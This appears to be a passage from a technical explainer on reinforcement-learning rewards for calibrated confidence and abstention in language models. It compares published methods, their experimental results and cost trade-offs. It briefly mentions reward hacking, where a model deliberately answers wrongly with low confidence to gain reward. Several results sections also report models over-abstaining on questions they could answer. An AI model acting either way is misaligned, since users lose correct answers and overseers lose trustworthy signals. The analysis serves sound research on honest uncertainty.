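### The break-even point of the ternary reward

Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *a*. An answer with chance *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering pays more than abstaining when

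$$2p - 1 > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

The plain ternary reward has *a* = 0 and a break-even point of 50%. Setting *a* to −0.5 lowers it to 25%, and setting *a* to 0.5 raises it to 75%. Setting *a* to −1 gives the right-or-wrong reward, which always favors guessing.

GRPO applies the same test to each group of rollouts, so an abstention gains probability when the share of attempts that are right is below (1 + *a*)/2. In the Nobel example that share was 33%, so the abstention would lose probability if *a* were −0.5.

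Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of these three values and tested it on CRAG with web pages supplied. The share of right answers below is calculated from their other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
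| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The abstention rate rises with the break-even point, as expected. The table also gives a rough idea of which questions the model stopped answering. When *a* went from 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers, which is within the 50% to 75% range the formula predicts. When *a* went from −0.5 to 0, the share was only 13%, below the predicted 25% to 50%. The model trained at −0.5 was probably still attempting many questions on which abstaining would have earned more reward on average, even at that lenient setting. These comparisons are inconclusive because they use net differences between separately trained models.

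Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, but their truthfulness score favors that reward because it uses the same three values. If an abstention is worth half as much to the user as a right answer, the models trained with *a* = −0.5, the neutral reward and *a* = 0.5 score 38.5, 49.2 and 51.6, so the model trained with *a* = 0.5 does best. If an abstention is worth minus half a point, they score 23.1, 25.2 and 17.9, and the neutral model scores slightly higher than the one designed for that user. The formula is a good starting point for choosing *a*, but neighboring values are worth trying too.

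The model's caution carried over to mathematics, which was not in its training data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

### Setting the threshold through the penalty

A developer can also fix the abstention reward at zero and vary the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of *L* puts the break-even point at *L*/(1 + *L*), as shown earlier. Setting this equal to a desired threshold *t* and solving for *L* gives

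$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Desired threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent abstention reward *a* = 2*t* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.98 |

The last two columns describe the same incentive in different units. Subtracting *a* from all three ternary rewards and dividing by 1 − *a* turns one form into the other. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so both forms produce identical advantages. The choice matters in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, because a penalty of 99 then produces very large updates. The form with *a* keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

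Either form trains the model for a single threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all thresholds. They drew *t* at random for each training question, stated it and the matching penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the reply accordingly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with GRPO.

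The attempt failed. The model abstained more as training went on, but its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold in the prompt. It declined too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy there often fell below that of a model trained only for correctness. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. They instead had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

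### A reward for honest confidence

The best-known reward of this kind comes from Damani and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence *c*, and the verifier sets *z* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the correctness score minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

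A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². Suppose the answer has chance *p* of being right. The correctness term is worth *p* on average, and the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², as in the earlier discussion of the Brier score. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. That reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If two candidate answers have chances of 0.7 and 0.2 of being right, giving them with those confidences earns 0.49 and 0.04 on average.

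For the answer with a 70% chance, the possible statements compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average reward changes little when stated confidence is close to the true chance of being correct. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by only 0.04, while the reward for a single reply stated at 0.9 is 0.99 if correct and −0.81 if wrong. The model needs many graded replies to distinguish such a small difference from noise.

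Damani and colleagues skip the division by the standard deviation, so each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. For the Nobel question, that mean is −0.175.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi Pirandello, 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.685 |
| Thomas Mann, 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.135 |
| Eugene O'Neill, 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.185 |
| Thomas Mann, 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.635 |

The right answer gains most, even though its confidence was low. A wrong answer with suitably low confidence also gains a little, and the confident error loses most. The update applies to the whole rollout, so the second row slightly reinforces the name "Thomas Mann" as well as the low confidence stated after it, though the fourth row outweighs that effect here.

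### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with 32 rollouts per question. Every question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, each for a third of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and then its confidence.

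They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone and with several other ways of getting a confidence score. One used a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Another used an abstention reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the neutral ternary reward rescaled. To measure the confidence of the model trained with this reward, they told it at test time never to abstain.

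| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

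The margin of error on HotpotQA accuracy is about three points, so the calibration term did not detectably reduce accuracy there. The abstention reward improved calibration only slightly. Damani and colleagues explain that it teaches the model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%, and that a model that learns to decline hard questions may stop learning to answer them.

After training on mathematics, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.67 against 0.78. A developer who can run two models may therefore get a better ranking from the classifier, at least within the training domain. RLCR's benefit over correctness training also varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, against 0.38 for correctness training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the gap was smaller, at 0.23 against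 0.36.

The written analysis accounts for a small part of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Where speed matters, a developer can drop the analysis and keep most of the calibration improvement.

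### The logarithmic reward

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the confidence instead of a squared error. The reward is log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The expected reward is *p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*). Its slope, *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), is zero only at *c* = *p*, so the logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule.

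The logarithmic score differs from the squared error mainly near certainty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by 0.15, and stating 0.99 lowers it by 0.78, about five times as much. Under the squared error, the penalty only doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08. Under the logarithmic score, a single wrong answer given with a confidence of exactly 1 would receive an infinite penalty.

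Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by clipping the stated confidence to between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant, before they compute the reward. The largest penalty is then log ε, which is finite. But the reward no longer changes beyond these limits, so a model that is right 99.99% of the time gains nothing by stating a confidence above 1 − ε.

Clipping matters more in practice when the model can state its confidence only as a whole number from 0 to 10, as in *Rewarding Doubt*. Only 0 and 10 are clipped, and ε sets the probability of being correct above which "10" has a higher expected reward than "9". That threshold is 96% with an illustrative ε of 0.01 and about 98% with 0.001.

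This reward has no separate term for correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues let the model write its answer, then hold the answer fixed and train only the confidence tokens. This keeps accuracy stable and rules out confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly with low confidence to get a higher reward. They used PPO to train a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions from TriviaQA, and each run took seven days on a single graphics card.

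Before training, the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59, with an accuracy of 63%. Self-consistency, a strong alternative that needs no training, uses the agreement among several sampled answers as the confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82, but it needs several samples for every question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over, without further training, to unseen multiple-choice tasks on common sense and medicine.

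Damani and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effects of this design's parts. In the first, they kept RLCR's correctness term but replaced the squared error with the logarithm. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5% and ECE 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary RLCR's 62.1% and 0.03. ECE on the six other sets was 0.21 for both. In the second, they started from the correctness-trained model and applied a squared-error reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was fairly low at 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point, so the result doesn't show that rewarding only the analysis and confidence always has this effect.

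### From many thresholds to one score

Abstention rewards and confidence rewards are closely related. Wu and colleagues consider a user with threshold *t*, who sees an answer if its stated confidence is at least *t* and an abstention otherwise. They score the outcome with the bounded abstention reward described above, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention. They then average this score over users with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1.

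Users with thresholds up to *c* see the answer, and the rest see an abstention. The average reward for a right answer is

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = c + (c - c^2) = 2c - c^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$\int_0^c (-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -c + (c - c^2) = -c^2$$

Since 2*c* − *c*² equals 1 − (1 − *c*)², this is exactly the RLCR reward. Using it in effect trains the model for every possible threshold at once, which putting random thresholds in the prompt failed to do. Averaging also removes a source of noise, because each reply receives its average reward over all thresholds instead of the reward for one randomly drawn threshold.

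The even spread is a choice, and other spreads give other rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out the general case. They give each threshold a weight *w*(*t*) that is never negative, and add up the rewards that use the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). A right answer then earns *f*(*c*) and a wrong one *g*(*c*):

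$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

They prove that under any such reward, stating confidence honestly is optimal and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. They also prove a converse for smooth rewards in which higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. If one of these rewards has both properties, it must be a weighted sum of this kind, plus a constant that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

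The weight 2(1 − *t*) gives the RLCR reward. A weight of 1 at every threshold gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The plain logarithmic reward is not in the family, because it falls without limit for a right answer as the stated confidence approaches zero. Wu and colleagues obtain a similar reward by concentrating the thresholds near 0 and 1 and cutting off both ends at ε. Their reward is the clipped logarithmic reward, up to a scale factor and a constant, plus a bonus of log((1 − ε)/ε) for a right answer, which is about 4.6 when ε is 0.01.

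The choice of weights decides which mistakes in confidence cost most. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average losses from misstating it by 0.2 are:

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 2*c* − *c*² | −*c*² | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic | log *c* | log(1 − *c*) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Brier-log hybrid | *c* | *c* + log(1 − *c*) | 0.13 | 0.05 |

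The rows use different scales, so the useful comparison is within each row. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while the hybrid penalizes overconfidence almost three times as much as underconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model would get the highest reward under all three, but training doesn't produce perfect calibration in practice, and Tan and colleagues report that their trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. The hybrid is a sensible choice for the pharmacist who ignores everything below 0.95, but RLCR's symmetry is easier to defend for general use.

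### Results with the averaged rewards

Wu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also tested a confidence estimate that requires no extra tokens. It comes from the critic, a second network that PPO trains and GRPO does not use. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates the probability that the reply is correct.

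Their main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Even spread of thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Thresholds concentrated near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
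| Critic of the correctness-trained model | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The confidence rewards clearly did not reduce accuracy, although differences of a few points mean little with only 100 problems. The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved far more problems. The critic had the lowest calibration error, so a developer who already trains with PPO should try it before building anything else.

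In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with GRPO, using a reward of 2*c* − *c*² for correct answers and −*c*² for wrong ones, where *c* is the model's stated confidence. They tested it on five sets of factual questions and compared it with ways of correcting confidence that need less computation. One of these is temperature scaling, which fits a single constant after training and uses it to rescale all the model's confidences.

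| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| GRPO with the averaged reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the confident errors but lowered accuracy by three points. Only GRPO improved all three columns. In a separate test on 500 questions, the same reward gave an ECE of 0.133 when the model wrote its confidence as a decimal and 0.234 when it wrote a whole number.

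Guo and colleagues then used the model's confidence to decide when to retrieve documents. The system retrieved them for 48% of the questions and answered 41.6% correctly, compared with 25.9% without retrieval and 28.4% with retrieval for every question. The untrained model's confidence did not work for this purpose, and the system answered only 21.8% correctly when it used it.

They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, where a system can still step in before the answer. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, writing the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5*p* exceeds 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is below 4/7, or 57%. On 1,100 held-out questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose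 from 39.3% to 76.0%, and accuracy rose from 29.7% to 46.6%. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from following the required format more often. In a related test across several question sets, the untrained model wrote the required final answer line only 59% of the time, and the trained one almost always did.

### Calibration outside the training domain

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the six other question sets combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model was far too confident, with 12% accuracy and an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions, it had 91% accuracy and an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy can only come from too little confidence. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it claimed near-certainty about everything and most of its answers happened to be correct. On TriviaQA, RLCR had 61% accuracy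 and an ECE of 0.06.

The mathematics-trained model of Wu and colleagues shows the same pattern on SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The improved ranking supports this conclusion, but the confidence levels support it only in part. The model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, so a calibration error of 0.46 implies that its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%. The critic, which had done well on mathematics, had a calibration error of 0.67.

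Pooling several question sets can hide such errors. Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.049 for their trained model on one overall evaluation, but an aggregate of 0.119 when they break the results down by dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the model was right 28% of the time and its average confidence works out at 44%. On TriviaQA, it was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of 48%. When answers from both sets fall in the same confidence bins, overconfidence on one set offsets underconfidence on the other. Developers should therefore compute ECE separately for each kind of question they expect.

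Confidence that is too high or too low overall is easier to fix, because a few hundred graded questions from the new domain are often enough to fit a correction such as temperature scaling. But a correction that only stretches or shifts the confidence scale keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. If the model gives its right and wrong answers similar confidence, it needs further training in the new domain.

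## Keeping labels up to date, and what it costs

A self-knowledge label records what the model could do when the developer sampled its answers. Training then changes the model, so a label that was right at the start can be wrong by the end.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time before training. With a threshold of 50%, the question is labeled "unknown", and its preference pair ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, answering scores −0.4 on average, so the pair trains the model toward the better choice. If training on other questions then raises the success rate to 70%, answering scores +0.4 on average, but the pair still trains the model to abstain.

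Changes of this kind can be large. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. The model had abstained on only 6% of them before training, so at least 11.6 points of the gain came from questions it had answered wrongly. When Wei and colleagues used a similar reward on CRAG, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3% with web pages supplied but only from 40.1% to 42.8% without them. Labels probably go out of date faster when the model can get better at using documents than when it has to rely on memory.

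A developer can check for outdated labels after training by sampling ten new answers to each of a few hundred training questions, with a prompt that tells the model always to answer, and counting the labels that have changed. Some labels change by chance. If "known" means at least five right out of ten, a question with a steady 50% success rate gets two different labels in 47% of repeated tests. The developer should therefore also label the same questions twice with the original model, using the same prompt, and compare the two rates of disagreement.

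### Three arrangements of answers and labels

Answers go out of date, as labels do. A rejected reply of "Thomas Mann" is useful while the model tends to give that answer, but much less useful once it stops. Training methods differ in whether they renew the answers or the labels.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | What judges them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | The model before training | Labels from before training |
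| PPO with a reward model | The current model | A reward model trained on labels from before training |
| GRPO with a verifier | The current model | A fresh check against the reference answer |

Cheng and colleagues tried PPO as well as DPO. They used their answer-or-abstain pairs to train a reward model, which gives replies a numerical score, and then used it to score the language model's new replies to the same questions. For the question that rose from 30% to 70%, the reward model was trained only on pairs that rank the refusal above a wrong answer. It had no pairs comparing the refusal with a right answer to that question, and no reference answer to check against. Its score for a newly learned right answer is therefore extrapolated from other questions.

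New answers alone brought no visible benefit, as PPO reached a truthful rate of 76.5% on TriviaQA and DPO reached 77.9%. However, the truthful rate can't be used to detect stale labels, because the test labels also describe the original model. If the trained model declines a question it has since learned to answer, the abstention still counts as correct.

A verifier's grade for an answer stays valid as long as the reference answer does. Whether GRPO encourages abstention then depends on how the replies in the current group compare.

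### How a GRPO group treats an abstention

Of two groups of four rollouts under the ternary reward, one has a single right answer, as in the earlier Nobel example, and the other has two.

| | One right, two wrong, one abstention | Two right, one wrong, one abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | +1, −1, −1, 0 | +1, +1, −1, 0 |
| Mean | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +1.51 | +0.90 |
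| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.90 | −1.51 |
| Advantage of the abstention | +0.30 | −0.30 |

As before, the abstention's advantage has the opposite sign to the group's mean. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out, the mean of a group of *G* rollouts with $n_c$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers is $(n_c - n_w)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention's advantage in full:

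$$\hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{n_w - n_c}{\sqrt{G\,(n_c + n_w) - (n_c - n_w)^2}}$$

The denominator is positive whenever the rewards in the group differ, so the sign depends only on whether wrong answers outnumber right ones.

For the question whose success rate rises from 30% to 70%, a group of eight with one abstention typically has two right and five wrong answers at the start of training, which gives the abstention an advantage of +0.44. Later in training, the group typically has five right and two wrong, and the advantage becomes −0.44 without anyone having to relabel the question.

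Wei and colleagues divide the groups more simply, into "pro-abstention" groups, which contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" groups, which contain an abstention and at least one right answer. They say the reward penalizes abstention in the second type, but this is true only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. A group with one right answer, six wrong ones and an abstention would count as anti-abstention, yet the abstention's advantage is +0.90. They did observe abstention becoming rarer over training in the groups with a right answer, which fits the formula if right answers outnumbered wrong ones in enough of those groups. Developers can tell from the training logs whether the reward encourages or penalizes abstention by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers in a group, instead of checking for a single right answer.

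A small group of attempts gives a noisy estimate of whether the model should abstain. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, right answers will still outnumber wrong ones in 13% of groups of seven. The update then discourages abstention when it should encourage it. With groups of 15, this happens 5% of the time. The model makes new attempts each time the question comes up, so these errors tend to cancel out, whereas a wrong fixed label causes the same error every time.

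Judging whether the model should abstain also depends on the model still attempting answers. If seven of eight rollouts abstain, the one remaining attempt determines the sign of the advantage for abstaining. If all eight abstain, every advantage is zero and the group provides no evidence about whether the model could now answer. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs with the ternary reward, the model reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

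### Rewards that compute a fresh label

Some methods explicitly label each question as known or unknown from each new group of rollouts. Gao and colleagues treat a question as known if at least one rollout is right. A right answer then earns 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no rollout is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same test on groups of 16 in *REIN*, as one part of a larger reward. They stress that the label describes the current model at a particular group size and sampling settings, and doesn't establish whether the model holds the knowledge at all.

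As Wei and colleagues describe, one right answer in a group is enough to make these rewards discourage abstention. In the group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, Gao and colleagues' reward gives the abstention an advantage of −0.58 instead of +0.30. Their labels are current, but the standard for "known" is lenient and changes with the group size. If every rollout attempts an answer, a question is equally likely to be labelled "known" or "unknown" at a success rate of 16% for groups of four, 8% for eight and 4% for 16.

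Gao and colleagues tested these three sizes on Natural Questions. The truthfulness scores below are calculated from their other figures, which add up to slightly more than 100% for groups of four.

| Rollouts per group | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% | 20.2 |
| 8 | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| 16 | 41.8% | 16.0% | 42.2% | 25.8 |

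The paper attributes the poor result for groups of four to mislabeling. A model with a 25% chance of answering a question correctly gets all four attempts wrong 32% of the time, which means many questions it can sometimes answer are labeled unknown. That chance falls to 10% with eight attempts and 1% with 16. Going from eight to 16 doubled the sampling but did not improve the results.

Pan and colleagues keep the ternary reward's 50% break-even point and strengthen its signal. They add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the abstention's advantage, where $\hat{p} = n_c/(n_c + n_w)$ is the share of the group's attempts that are right. For the two groups of four above, the advantages grow from +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.63 and −0.63. They add this term after normalization because changing the abstention's reward would also change the other replies' advantages. In the group with one right answer, giving the abstention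 a reward of 0.33 raises the group's mean and lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The benefit of the stronger signal is modest. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, it beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with one training run for each. The plain reward already follows the model's changing success rate, so the stronger signal may have little to add.

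### Two tests of how well labels fit the model

An ideal experiment on stale labels would train a model twice with the same reward and algorithm, once with labels made at the start and once with labels updated during training. Two published experiments come close, but each also changes something else.

Cheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, to train Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from two other models of the same size. The truthful rate for each set of these labels is the sum of right answers and correct abstentions.

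| Source of the labels | Right answers | Correct abstentions | Declined although known | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% | 61.9% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model declined about four-fifths of the questions it could answer. But it also made fewer errors, so it had become more cautious in general. Cheng and colleagues note that both borrowed sets contained many more "unknown" labels than Llama's own. Some of the damage may therefore come from the number of "unknown" labels rather than from which questions they were attached to. A control that used Llama's own labels, with known questions removed until the proportions matched, would have separated the two effects.

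Another model's labels are an imperfect substitute for a model's own old labels, which are probably wrong about its current abilities on fewer questions. But a model that improves during training also ends up with too many "unknown" labels, so it will probably abstain too often. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be.

Wei and colleagues added fixed labels from their 256-sample rule to online training. On questions marked unknown, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response, and they kept the usual reward for the other questions. The results below are averages over four question sets with documents supplied. The shares of right answers and abstentions are calculated from the other columns.

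| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Right-or-wrong with fixed labels | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% | 11.7 |
| Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |
| Ternary with fixed labels | 42.1% | 18.9% | 39.0% | 23.2 |

Fixed labels improved results with the right-or-wrong reward, but with the ternary reward they lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2, with a drop on all four sets. The rate of wrong answers hardly changed, so almost all of the drop came from right answers that became abstentions. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels not being updated as the model's knowledge changes.

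That explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of over-abstention, but the reward values also changed when the labels were added. On questions marked unknown, an abstention earned 1 instead of 0, and even a right answer earned −1, so a model that had learned the answer was punished for giving it. This would make any stale label more harmful than necessary, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels' age from that of the harsher rewards. Renewing the 256-sample labels halfway through while keeping the reward values the same would separate them.

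The test also captures only labels that go stale on questions with a starting success rate near zero. A question with a 30% success rate is almost certain to get a right answer in 256 attempts, so this rule marks it as known both before and after its rate rises to 70%. With a threshold of one half, many more questions are close enough to cross it, so the 2.4-point drop may understate the effect of stale labels there.

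### Renewing the pairs at intervals

The semi-online schedules introduced earlier let DPO train on recent answers. Lanchantin and colleagues tested several values of *s*, the number of updates between refreshes, on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 math problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the model's replies to open-ended requests with another model's.

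| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates recovered everything that offline training had lost. The comparison is imperfect because the semi-online and online runs also updated DPO's reference model, while the offline run did not. On the open-ended requests, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, and the gap was even larger.

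Neither task involved abstention. A mathematics pair sets a right answer against a wrong one, and those labels don't go out of date. The gap therefore comes from old answers, not old labels. Answer-or-abstain pairs have both problems, so refreshing them might help more, but the experiments don't test this.

For a single pass over the questions, refreshing need not add any sampling. An offline run samples every question before training starts. A semi-online run can sample each question shortly before it is needed:

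1. Take the questions for the next *s* updates and sample ten answers to each from the current model, telling it always to answer.
2. Grade the answers, and label each question by comparing its success rate with the threshold.
3. Build the pairs, train for *s* updates, copy the new weights into the generating model and repeat.

Each question still needs ten answers, and its label is never more than *s* updates old. Step 1 includes the instruction to answer because a model that has begun to abstain may otherwise produce too few attempts to measure, or no wrong answer to reject. The developer can no longer reuse the labels in another run.

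Semi-online DPO needs more care than a single offline run. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, made this less common. In online DPO on mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made replies collapse to a very short length. On open-ended requests, refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable to use. Wei and colleagues rebuilt their DPO pairs after each full pass, and results improved for three rounds but got worse in the fourth.

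### A cost formula

The computing cost of any of these runs has two parts:

$$C = N K R\,(g + v) + M\,t$$

*N* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of replies the model samples each time it visits a question, and *R* is the number of visits. *g* is the cost of generating a reply, and *v* is the cost of checking it. *M* is the number of replies used in training, counting repeats, and *t* is the cost of training on one of them.

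If an online run uses 8 samples per question and 3 epochs (passes over the data), it generates, checks and trains on 24 replies per question. A DPO run with one pair per question and one epoch trains on only 2 replies per question, but it first needs 10 or 256 samples per question for labelling. For the 78,899 training questions that Cheng and colleagues used, the model would generate about 0.8 million replies for DPO with 10 samples per question, 1.9 million for the online run and 20 million for DPO with 256 samples.

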